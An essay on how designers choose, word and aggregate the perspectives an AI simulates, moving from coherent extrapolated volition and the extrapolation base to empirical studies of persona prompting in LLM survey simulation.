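# Designer control over which perspectives an AI simulates, and how

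## What does it mean to simulate other people's perspectives instead of including them?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected for longer. Whoever builds a very powerful AI has to give it some goal, and a goal they write down will contain their current mistakes. One proposal is that the AI should instead work out people's extrapolated volition and act on that.

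This leaves open whose reflection counts. If everyone's counts, each living person is an input to the procedure. If only a small group's counts, such as the system's designers, other people can still matter, but only through the AI's prediction of what they would think. Such a prediction is a simulated perspective, meaning a model's output presented as the view of a person or group nobody has asked. Somebody then has to choose which kinds of people the AI simulates, how it describes them and how it combines their views.

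### Extrapolated volition and the extrapolation base

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is there. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him.

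The real Fred lacks only one fact that the Fred who chooses well has, so hardly anyone would object to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different educations would lead him to write different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread" and uses "distance" for the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated volition to the person it belongs to. If the distance is great enough, Fred cannot check the result because he would find it incomprehensible.

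Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for applying this to a whole species. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of humankind and act where they agree. A strong, settled preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky would also require more agreement for the AI to steer humanity toward a particular future than to rule one out. The programmers still choose the starting point, though the extrapolated volition may later replace the procedure they wrote.

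Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term "extrapolation base" for the set of people whose volitions go into the procedure. For CEV, the base is every human now alive, including small children and uncontacted tribes. It excludes the dead, other mammals and any thinking beings elsewhere in the universe. A narrow base is a small group, such as the people who built the AI.

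### The case for a narrow base

If the designers care about everyone, ideal reflection should preserve that concern and correct the ignorance that makes well-meaning people do harm. The designers' extrapolated volition will then take everyone into account, so extrapolating the rest of humanity separately looks redundant.

Arbital reaches a version of this argument when it considers whether to include all mammals in the extrapolation base. One reason not to is that if people ought to protect mammals, extrapolated humans will see this and do so, whereas including mammals from the start could make an error permanent. Another is that caring about an animal's welfare does not commit anyone to being ruled by its extrapolated preferences, which might be very strange. Arbital concedes that designers could use both reasons to justify leaving out the rest of humanity. They could argue that their extrapolated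 selves will choose to extrapolate everyone if that is right, and that starting with only the designers avoids building in a mistake if it is wrong.

The argument is good if its premises are accepted. Anyone who trusts extrapolation to lead a decent person to the right answer on hard moral questions would need a reason not to trust it about whose views should count.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same trust. When a correspondent suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one, Yudkowsky asked, "What if our best are not good enough?" Even the best people would need further extrapolation, and a procedure that could repair their faults should also repair everyone else's, so selecting them gains little. Yudkowsky adds that programmers who wrote their own test of wisdom into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.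 This is an argument against extrapolating only from the wise and kind, but it applies at least as well to extrapolating only from the programmers.

Perfect extrapolation would seem to make the breadth of the base unimportant. Breadth matters if extrapolation is imperfect, or if a person's starting point affects where their reflection ends. In either case, ten designers with similar backgrounds may share an error, and no one else's volition is included to offset it.

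Arbital's own preference for the broad base rests mainly on fairness and politics. People whom a project leaves out can get angry and withdraw their support, and "everyone now alive" is a simple group that rival parties could accept without first agreeing whose values are better. Arbital also considers giving the project's contributors a single yes-or-no vote, based on their combined extrapolated volition, on the outcome of everyone's extrapolated volition. This would let them block the outcome, but not edit it, if most of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection.

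The argument for the narrow base also has a gap. Concern for a stranger gives a designer a reason to act on the stranger's wishes, but no information about what they are. The designer, or the designer's extrapolated self, has to get that information from somewhere else.

### Why a narrow base needs simulation

Extrapolating what someone would want involves simulating them, as an everyday example from Arbital shows. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that instead. You simulated your friend by taking your model of their mind and imagining what they would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator. The model was crude, but it didn't need to be better because your friend could refuse the lemonade. Designers who want to do right by several billion strangers would need the AI to simulate those people in the same way, on much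 more important matters.

CEV also has to model social interaction as well as individual minds, because its formula refers to what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains that the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone "in a padded cell". People predictably deal with other people, and some of those interactions make them kinder. When the base is all of humanity, everyone in the modeled interactions belongs to the base. If the base is ten designers, they might grow up only with one another, which would still leave them isolated from everyone else. Or they might grow up among simulated outsiders, who influence what the ten come to want but whose own volitions are not counted.

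Reflecting with others may not be better than reflecting alone. Commenting on the padded-cell passage in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) notes that groups suffer from groupthink and favor their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy. A designer persuaded by this might choose solitary reflection, which would remove the need for simulated companions. But a solitary thinker who wants to be fair to dairy farmers still has to find out what they would want.

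Broad and narrow bases both rely on simulating people. Yudkowsky's full CEV would use "a detailed model of each individual mind", built from something like a readout of the person's brain or an approximation to one, without needing to interview anyone. The two kinds of base differ in how they use the models. A broad base includes a particular person because she is alive, and her extrapolated wishes, as modeled, count directly toward the result. In a narrow base, a model of her is evidence for somebody else's judgment, and no rule guarantees that the AI will model her at all, or that it will model her rather than a type she roughly resembles. The extrapolated designers might decide to give her an equal say, or they might decide, from whatever models they had, that she does not need one.

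There is some reason to expect those models to be coarse, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be a person, with a person's claims to decent treatment. Yudkowsky notes that a ban on sentient simulations could limit the accuracy of predictions about individuals and might also introduce systematic biases. CEV could still work under such a ban, since the AI might predict the broad agreement of a whole population more reliably than it predicts any one member. Population averages are less useful to a designer who needs to know how a policy would look to a small and unusual group.

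### Persona prompting

No existing system extrapolates anyone's volition. The closest working technique is persona prompting, in which a user instructs a language model to answer as a described person. The description is the persona. A short one, with a question attached, might read:

> You are Teresa, 58, a home-care worker in a small town in northern Portugal. You left school at 16, you go to Mass most Sundays and you look after your elderly mother. Should a hospital be allowed to replace its night nurses with robots if it spends the savings on more nurses during the day? Answer in three sentences.

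The model will generate three sentences in Teresa's voice without any Portuguese care worker taking part. It will base them on patterns it learned in training about how people of this description write and talk, or how others write about them.

Even this small example involves many decisions. The writer gave Teresa an age, a job, a region, a level of schooling, a religious practice and a dependent mother. She might also be a union representative, or have spent a month on a night ward herself, and either detail would change what the model has to work from. The question presents a trade-off between night and day staffing and leaves no opening for Teresa to ask why the hospital cannot afford both. Someone who wants a range of opinion will write more personas and choose which attributes to vary, such as age, faith or occupation. That person then has to combine the answers into one, perhaps by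 counting them, averaging them or having the model write a summary.

Experiments with personas can keep the language model fixed, change only the description, the list of dimensions or the method of combination, and measure how much the output changes. The results are direct evidence of how description and procedure shape a simulated view, but much weaker evidence of how an ideal extrapolator would perform. Teresa is a type, not a real person, and a language model asked to play her produces something like what such a woman might say today rather than what she would want after years of reflection. An extrapolator with access to real minds might also need no written description. So a language model's misrepresentation of farmers doesn't show that a far more capable system would misrepresent them too.

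However, the analogy is closer for the choices designers make before any prediction. Even a flawless model of Teresa does not help people whom nobody decided to model. The original proposal also leaves some room for crude modeling, since Yudkowsky allows that guesses about present-day individuals based on "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some aspects of what humanity wants.

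### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum sorts these choices by treating CEV as a form of social choice, a procedure that derives a group decision from individual views. Every such procedure requires three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers have to make all three at the outset and cannot leave them to the AI.

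Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. If a car learns its driving style from its occupants, they have standing and everyone else is denied it, including the people who live with the pollution. This matters because one study Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car drives. The nearest equivalent in a simulation is the choice of which traits vary among the personas. If they vary by age, sex and income, they can include a poor old man, but a deaf person will appear only by accident.

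The match with Baum's idea of standing is not exact. For Baum, people have standing if their values go into the procedure, so with a narrow base, strictly only the designers have it. Simulated people have something weaker, which depends on the designers' regard for them. Standing also belongs to individuals, while the choice of a dimension of difference includes or omits whole kinds of people at once. A designer can therefore exclude someone without considering her, just by failing to think of the attribute that sets her apart.

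How an AI measures views matters because people don't always have one consistent set of views. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. An AI that watches her drive will conclude that she wants speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will conclude that she wants to save energy. There is a case for treating either conclusion as her "true" view. Baum also points to a review of 41 studies of how people value the future relative to the present. The measured discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing future gains more than present ones, to infinity, which means giving the future no value. Some of that variation reflects what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the measurement procedures.

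In a simulation, writing the persona and the question takes the place of measurement. It most resembles what Baum calls measurement by proxy, in which an available being describes the views that an unavailable one would have, as when a voter who cannot attend a meeting gives a proxy vote to a trusted associate. Baum uses this method for beings who cannot answer for themselves, such as future generations and ecosystems. A designer working from a narrow base extends it to people who are alive and could answer. An ordinary proxy vote is acceptable because the absent voter picks the associate, but the care workers whom Teresa is supposed to represent did not pick whoever wrote her persona.

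For aggregation, Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. A vocal minority of users wrote repeatedly and taught it obscenities that many other people did not want to hear. The design gave persistent users extra votes, though no one had intended it to. Simulated views raise the same issue, since someone decides how many personas each group gets and how much each answer counts, as well as which voting rule to use. Equal weights are not an obvious default. In a comment on Arbital's entry, one reader imagines a rich woman who wants weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist who wants every human who ever lived to count equally, and a mother of many who wants weight for future generations. With a narrow base, the combined view then goes to the extrapolated designers, who may give it as much or as little weight as they think right.

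### Agenda-setting power

All three decisions come before the final decision about what the AI should do. Political scientists have long argued over whether controlling such earlier steps counts as power. In the 1950s Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at which side prevailed when officials decided contested issues. By his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

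Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that this captures only one face of power. In a passage quoted in Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*, they write that A also exercises power by creating or reinforcing values and institutional practices that limit public debate to issues "comparatively innocuous to A". B then never gets to raise the issues that could hurt A, and A wins without a vote. They argue that when this is most successful, it cannot be identified with a decision on any specific issue, so a researcher who examines only decisions will miss it. They add that people who dominate in this way may not be aware of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

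Agenda-setting power, in this sense, is power over which questions, options and voices get considered, rather than over the final choice. Applying the idea to simulated people stretches it somewhat. Bachrach and Baratz wrote more about issues than voices, and A, the powerful actor in their account, has interests to protect, while designers who sincerely care about everyone may have none. But designers can exercise this power without a selfish motive, because whoever chooses the personas and the questions put to them narrows the possible results before anyone weighs an answer. Hubert advises students looking for this kind of power to watch for groups whose stories other people tell, a description that closely fits personas.

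A simulated person can't veto a proposal, and one of the New Haven disputes shows why that matters. The mayor, Richard Lee, was skilled at estimating what a local commission, the CAC, would support or reject. The commission neither initiated nor vetoed any of his proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had virtually no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it might equally be a sign of great power, if Lee proposed only what the commission wouldn't fight. Lee's forecast of the commission's reactions was something like a simulated perspective, but it constrained him because the commission existed and could have said no.

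A person who is only simulated has no veto and cannot protest at being left out. If the designers never think to include deaf people, there will be no deaf persona to complain. A persona that does exist answers the question its author wrote. Living people can object from outside the simulation, but only if they find out before the AI acts how the simulation represented them.

The ability to protest matters somewhat even in the argument for a broad base. Arbital leaves out thinking beings elsewhere in the universe partly because they "aren't here to protest". Yet it includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't help or hinder the project. Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring the dead, and that these people will have to live in the future that results. Under a narrow base, their inclusion depends on whether the designers thought of them.

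Yudkowsky treats a person's protest as decisive in ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Yudkowsky limits this rule to humans dealing with humans and expects an AI to need different precautions. The rule would seem to cover designers who write personas, since they are humans making claims about other humans, but they can apply it only if they let the people they portray see what they wrote.

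## Who decides which differences between people count?

The list of attributes in a persona like Teresa's has to leave out most of the ways people differ.

### More kinds of people than personas

Suppose a designer describes people by sex (2 values), age band (4), schooling (5), region (5), type of work (4) and household (3). Those six attributes give 2 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 kinds of person, and a set of 100 personas covers at most about 4% of them. Adding one more yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the person has a disability, doubles the total to 4,800, so the same 100 personas cover at most about 2%.

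The problem is somewhat less severe than the 4% figure suggests. Real populations are spread unevenly across the possible kinds of people, so the 100 most common kinds could include far more than 4% of the population. It also helps to select personas carefully. 25 well-chosen personas are enough to include every pairing of values, so that each age band appears with each level of schooling and each region with each type of work. Including every combination of three values takes at least 100 personas.

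More computing power allows more personas, but it doesn't determine which differences between people they represent. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe a system called MatrAIx that holds 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with 1,290 dimensions of difference. Even if each dimension had only two values, the number of possible combinations would have 389 digits. Any dimension the system's builders overlooked would be missing from every record.

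Leaving one dimension out of a simulation can hide objections from almost half the people affected. Suppose 40% of the people affected by a proposed dam live downstream, and 90% of them object. The other 60% live upstream, and 20% of them object. Overall, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% object. Now suppose the personas vary only by age and sex, that neither is related to where people live or what they think of the dam, and that each persona gives its group's most common answer. In every age and sex group, 48% object and 52% don't, so every persona accepts the dam and the simulation shows no objections.

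If the designers add where people live, all the downstream personas object and all the upstream ones accept, so 40% object overall. With or without this detail, a majority of the personas would approve the dam, as would a majority of the real people. But without it, the designers don't learn that nine in ten people downstream object, which they would want to know before deciding on compensation or whether to build the dam at all.

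This result depends on the assumption about the most common answers. If the personas' answers varied as much as people's do, 48% of them would object even if location were left out, and the total would be right. But the objections would be spread evenly over every age and sex group, so nothing would connect them to the river. Current language models fall between these cases, because their answers vary within a group but much less than people's do.

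### Persona detail in a Korean survey experiment

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how answers change with the amount of detail in a persona. They took 640 fictional Korean profiles, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region, and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as each person, choosing between two positions. The human answers came from two national surveys of roughly 3,000 people each.

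The full personas contained demographic details and a narrative about the person's life. A shorter version kept only sex, age band, education and region. A third prompt told the model just that it was a South Korean citizen, and a fourth gave it no persona. The table shows the percentage choosing the first of the two positions.

| First position, and the alternative | Full persona | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | People |
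|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment first, over growth | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Penalties, over voluntary efforts | 43 | 38 | 16 | 18 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation, over energy transition | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Renewable technology, over recycling technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Flexible work, over higher leave benefits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Childcare support, over a better curriculum | 79 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 58 |
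| Tax benefits, over cash support | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Looser loan limits, over reserved housing | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average distance from people, in points | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | – |

On climate technology, real respondents split almost evenly between renewables and recycling. With no persona, the model always chose renewables. Adding four demographic attributes lowered support for renewables to 76%, and adding the life stories lowered it to 12%. A designer who stopped at demographics would report that Koreans prefer renewable technology by three to one, while one who built more detailed personas with life stories would report that they prefer recycling technology by seven to one.

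Averaged over the eight questions, adding demographics cut the model's distance from the human figures from 41 points to 30, and adding the life stories brought no further improvement. But the effect of demographics varied widely between questions. They brought the model 50 points closer to people on climate adaptation and took it 40 points further away on housing. Some of the housing result may be luck, because the experimenters shuffled the order of the options, and a model that always picked the first one would score about 50%, close to the human 53%.

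The 12% figure for climate technology also depends on the model and the form of the question. Five other models given the same full personas put support between 46% and 71%. GPT-6-sol's figure rose from 12% to 94% when it answered the survey's original question, which had eight options. The overall mismatch with the public varied much less. The six models' answers differed from the Korean public's by 23 to 31 points on average, and GPT-6-sol's differed from the American public's by 33 points when it played 256 American personas.

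Jang and colleagues then looked at differences between groups, such as whether women favored a policy more than men did. In 110 such comparisons, the full personas got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. Many of the real differences were small enough to be noise, so chance-level results on those mean little. But in the 39 comparisons where real groups differed by more than five points, the personas were right 14 times and wrong 19 times. For example, 32% of personas aged 60 and over supported penalties for polluters, the lowest share of any persona age group. Among real people that age, 53% supported them, slightly more than among those under 30.

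### How much demographics predict about real people

One reason for these errors may be that demographics predict little about most opinions. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded attributes explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings in any dataset, and under 5% in seven of the ten.

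The same calculation gave 72% for how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarization has made votes predictable. The election survey recorded attitudes and behavior as well as demographics, so the 72% can't all be attributed to demographics.

They went on to test language models on survey questions that personal attributes predicted to different degrees. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a simple regression fitted to people's actual answers could explain. But when the attributes explained less than a tenth of the variance among people, they often didn't improve the language models' predictions. Those models are long out of date, but the link between people's attributes and their opinions is limited whichever model is used. A more capable model could find combinations of attributes that a simple regression misses,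 but it can't recover information that the description doesn't contain.

Much longer descriptions still leave most of the variance unexplained. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from the survey records of 14,000 real people in 28 European countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 statements of personal values, such as how much the person cared about tradition, wealth or adventure. Together, the attributes explained 19% of the variance in the same people's answers to 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

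For each question, Suchecki and Florès also withheld the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. About half of the variation that the personas had produced disappeared, and the model's answers came to depend on a few of the remaining attributes. When they withheld only the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. So a persona that lacks an important attribute still produces a definite answer, with no sign that anything is missing.

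### Beliefs, experiences and situations

If demographics predict so little, designers could describe people by what they believe or have lived through. Several recent experiments support this. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested personas written from people's answers to standard questions about values. In most combinations of model and country, these came closer to national opinion than personas built from traits such as age, gender and education. The gains were largest in places such as Ghana, which training data usually covers thinly. Adding the person's nationality helped the demographic personas a great deal and the value-based ones only a little.

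On health, Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, started with 33 mostly objective facts about each of 100 Americans, then added 30 items about their health habits and beliefs. The model's accuracy rose on all four questions. The biggest gain, from 59% to 75%, was on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost. Americans are almost evenly divided on that question, so 59% was not much better than guessing.

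Harry and Feng report that Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts so it could simulate them. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 83% as well as the real people matched their own answers when asked again later. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same team found structured survey data did about as well as interviews, but performance dropped significantly when a persona had only age, gender, race and political ideology.

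The drawback is that personas of this kind need information that only the people themselves can supply. Li and Yao's extra items included people's vaccination habits, and three of their four questions were about vaccines. Abels and colleagues took their value descriptions from the same survey that supplied their test questions. An attribute closer to the question predicts the answer better but leaves less to simulate. Whoever wrote Teresa's persona had no questionnaire from her and could only guess her beliefs.

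Simulations can be inaccurate even when the model is given people's beliefs and experiences. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested every combination of demographics, past experiences and attitudes for predicting people's privacy behavior. The most accurate combination, experiences and attitudes without demographics, reached 40.4%. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing both demographics and personality traits had no consistent effect on how well models imitated people changing their minds.

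Longer lists can also make simulations worse. Li and Yao had GPT-4.1 predict how nine American states would vote in 2024. It called eight states correctly with personas that gave little more than age, race and sex, but only five when income, education, marital status and other details were added. A language model had invented those extra details, which may have biased them. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality? (2026)* reports that models' internal representations of different personas moved closer together as experimenters added education, decision style and background to age and gender.

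Harry and Feng object to any fixed list of differences because people behave differently in different situations. They imagine a city testing the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. The model predicts that no wording will work if the personas include distrust of the authorities, and that every wording will work if they don't. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. Harry and Feng tried to capture this by letting the situation determine which role, such as parent or employee, the persona acts from. Their version came closer to people's real variability, but it failed to reproduce the main finding of the medical recruitment study they tested it on, that the most effective advertisement depended on how much a person trusted the health system.

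### Why designers use census categories

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier work and found that most studies settle on country, gender, age and education, with some adding income, politics, marital status or employment. They say this is because researchers need real answers from a group to check a simulation of it, and each finer category leaves fewer people to compare with. A survey of 3,000 may include hundreds of women over 60 but only a handful of deaf women over 60 who work nights. This favors attributes that surveys already record for many people, whatever question is being studied.

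The law is another source of categories. Britain's Equality Act protects people against discrimination on nine grounds, among them age, sex, race, religion and disability. A designer who wants to avoid unfair treatment could reasonably start there, and would do better than the usual persona study, which includes neither religion nor disability. But lawmakers chose these grounds to stop employers and landlords from mistreating people, so they had no reason to include a difference such as living below a dam.

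Habit and authority also influence which attributes designers use. Hu and Collier showed how little such attributes explain, but still defended the ones in their data as following "established best practices", such as those of the US Census Bureau. That census doesn't ask about religion, so a persona built only from its answers won't specify one. Researchers often don't discuss the matter. Harry and Feng cite a review of 63 persona studies in which only 35% reported anything about how representative their personas were.

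These categories mostly omit a person's relation to the decision at hand, such as living below a dam, working the night shift or depending on a service that is about to close. Such facts matter for some questions and not others, so no general-purpose list will contain them.

Census categories have an advantage over beliefs because outsiders can compare a set of personas with published population figures and see, for example, whether it has too few old people. They would find it much harder to check whether designers have included the right beliefs in the right proportions. Designers who describe people by their values also have to choose which values to ask about. Abels and colleagues used an established scheme with two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Political scientists designed it to compare whole societies,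 and it might not suit a dispute between neighbors. Replacing demographics with beliefs may therefore improve predictions while giving designers more discretion.

### Does better average fit settle the matter?

Still, most of the evidence supports using demographic personas over no persona at all. They accounted for nearly all of the average improvement in the Korean experiment. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing attributes across four American and German surveys, and on average every one of them beat using no persona. More elaborate personas aren't always better than demographic ones. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, derived personas from public records of people's behavior and found that these rarely beat basic demographics unless the personas belonged to the right demographic groups.

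However, a simulation can match a population's overall answers while badly misrepresenting which groups hold which views. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic descriptions of real survey respondents, including political views and party for Americans. When the models estimated a probability for each answer, their overall results for the United States came very close to the real distribution. But when the researchers used the simulated answers to identify the group that held a view most strongly, they got the wrong group in at least half of cases. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the simulated variation.

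Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a table giving the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the table, and on questions about values in 63 countries the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The comparison somewhat favors the table, which requires real answers to the same question. Still, on these surveys, having the model play each person added nothing to what the demographics already implied.

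Li and Yao's election forecasts show that a simulation can predict the right winner and still misrepresent the voters. GPT-4.1 correctly called California for Kamala Harris, but it had 98.2% of the simulated Californians voting for her and none for Donald Trump. In reality, 58.7% voted for Harris and 38.5% for Trump. Anyone who relied on the simulation to learn what Californians wanted would have missed more than a third of the voters.

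Models don't always make these errors about groups. In another part of their study, Jang and colleagues built personas from 498 real records in a 2017 Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The records gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive one, although their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average. The better result may have come from including each person's party, or the question may just have been easier, since the experimenters changed the question and the attributes together.

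Looking at how real people have answered a question seems to be the most reliable way to find out which attributes matter for it. Fröhling and colleagues got their best results by choosing the five attributes that correlated most strongly with people's actual answers. The results were worse when they asked language models to choose the attributes, and even the most consistent model picked the same attribute as most important in only 58% of runs. If nobody has yet put a question to the public, designers must guess which differences between people will matter.

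## How much does the wording of a persona change what it says?

After designers choose a persona's attributes, they still have to put them into words. They can tell the model to be the person or ask it about the person, and they can state the person's identity or let the model infer it from a name. They also decide how much detail to add and who writes it, so two designers who agree on every fact about a woman like Teresa may still give the model very different prompts.

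### One woman, three descriptions

Here are three ways to describe the same Portuguese woman.

| Role | Identity | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Plain label | "You are a Portuguese woman." |
| Third person | Structured list | "Think of a person of nationality 'Portuguese' and gender 'female'. How would she answer this question?" |
| Interview | Name | A transcript in which an interviewer asks the respondent's name and where she lives, and she answers "Ms. Carvalho" and "Portugal". The interviewer then asks the question. |

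The scheme comes from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 47 papers. To assign the role, 30 papers told the model directly to be someone, 14 used the third person and only four used an interview. To signal identity, 26 used a plain label, 12 a structured list and four a name. The three ways of assigning the role can each be combined with the three ways of signaling identity, which makes nine types of prompt.

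Different wordings give the model different information. A title and surname convey gender and suggest an ethnic background, but the model has to fill in the rest from its associations and can get it wrong. Lutz and colleagues used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, and a model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A label avoids that mistake but makes the group the most prominent fact about the person, which Lutz and colleagues suspected would bring out more stereotypes.

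### What the format changed

They tried all nine types, each in two phrasings, on five open models. The personas covered 15 groups, made by combining five racial or ethnic categories with man, woman and nonbinary person. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles in character. For eight of the groups, they also answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys.

Lutz and colleagues counted words in the self-descriptions that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white or male personas, a rough sign of stereotyping. Names and the interview format lowered this count in all five models.

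The format had its largest effect on the language of the responses. Although every prompt was in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions mainly in another language when told to "think of" a person with an explicit Hispanic label, and none when the same label appeared in an interview. But in Llama-3.1-8B, switching from a direct instruction to an interview raised the share from 8.3% to 12.6%.

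Survey answers changed much less. Lutz and colleagues measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from the real group's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and random answers scored 0.25. The best model scored about 0.14 with direct and third-person prompts and 0.12 with interviews that stated the person's race and gender. Interviews that gave only a name scored 0.14, so although names made the self-descriptions less stereotyped, they didn't make the opinions more accurate.

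That best model was OLMo-2-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model was good at identifying a group's most common answer, but it did worse than random because in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. Suppose 60% of a group favor a policy. A model that puts all its probability on "favor" gets the majority right but is 40 points off, while a 50-50 guess is 10 points off. A designer might do better with the larger model to learn what most care workers think, and with the smaller one to learn how divided they are.

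Larger models seem to depend less on the wording. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave models 41 personas and a set of questions with right answers, under 48 combinations of persona wording, question wording and randomness. Accuracy differed between two combinations by an average of 6.6 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. But even with the larger model, of the questions a persona got right under at least one combination, it got about half wrong under another. The combination also affected which persona scored highest or lowest. Answers to opinion questions could vary even more, because there is no right answer to constrain them.

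### Wording effects in newer models

Most of these models are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. The strongest evidence that wording hardly matters comes from *Stable Personas* (2026), whose personas expressed a characteristic at low, moderate or high intensity. The persona explained about 90% of the variation in scores, while the style of the prompt explained less than 1%.

However, the low and high personas were so far apart that the gap between them would account for most of the variation under almost any wording. Wording did affect the moderate personas, which averaged 15.1 when their intensity was stated on a scale and 21.1 when it was described in text. Even the higher figure was below the averages for the high-intensity personas, which ranged from 26 to 31 depending on the model.

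Other studies of small wording changes fit this pattern. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examines relationship advice from personas of native speakers of 12 languages. Rewording only the clause that made the persona a native speaker kept the direction of the main differences but changed their size and sometimes their statistical significance. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026), where models predicted clicks on advertisements, rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the average error by 8 to 30%.

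The framing of the role can matter much more. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trick questions such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?", which many people wrongly answer with "first." It reports that the model gave the tempting wrong answer in 10.2% of cases when the prompt said that a plausible wrong answer was the correct way to play the role. Under the other framings, the model never did so, even when playing people whose profiles described them as unreflective.

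### When a model writes the persona

Writing thousands of personas by hand is slow, so designers often have a language model do it. The prompt in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives the model a person's sex, age, education and income and asks for a biography of 120 to 150 words. The biography should include the person's name, race, personality, hobbies, family situation and most memorable experience. None of these details is in the data, so the model has to make them up, including the person's race.

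Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what such additions do to a simulated population. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, they generated about a million personas with six open models, in four tiers:

1. Census data only, giving each person's age, sex, race and state. No model wrote any of it.
2. Facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chose from fixed lists.
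3. Subjective traits such as political affiliation and leisure interests, which a model wrote freely.
4. A free-form life story, which a model wrote around the census facts.

They then had models vote as these people in American presidential elections, with 1,000 personas per state. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. As the share of model-written content grew, the simulated electorate moved left. In a simulation of the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B, every state eventually voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, although the models' training data probably included the results.

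The effect also appeared outside politics. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the detail changed the simulated preferences, but not that it made them less accurate.

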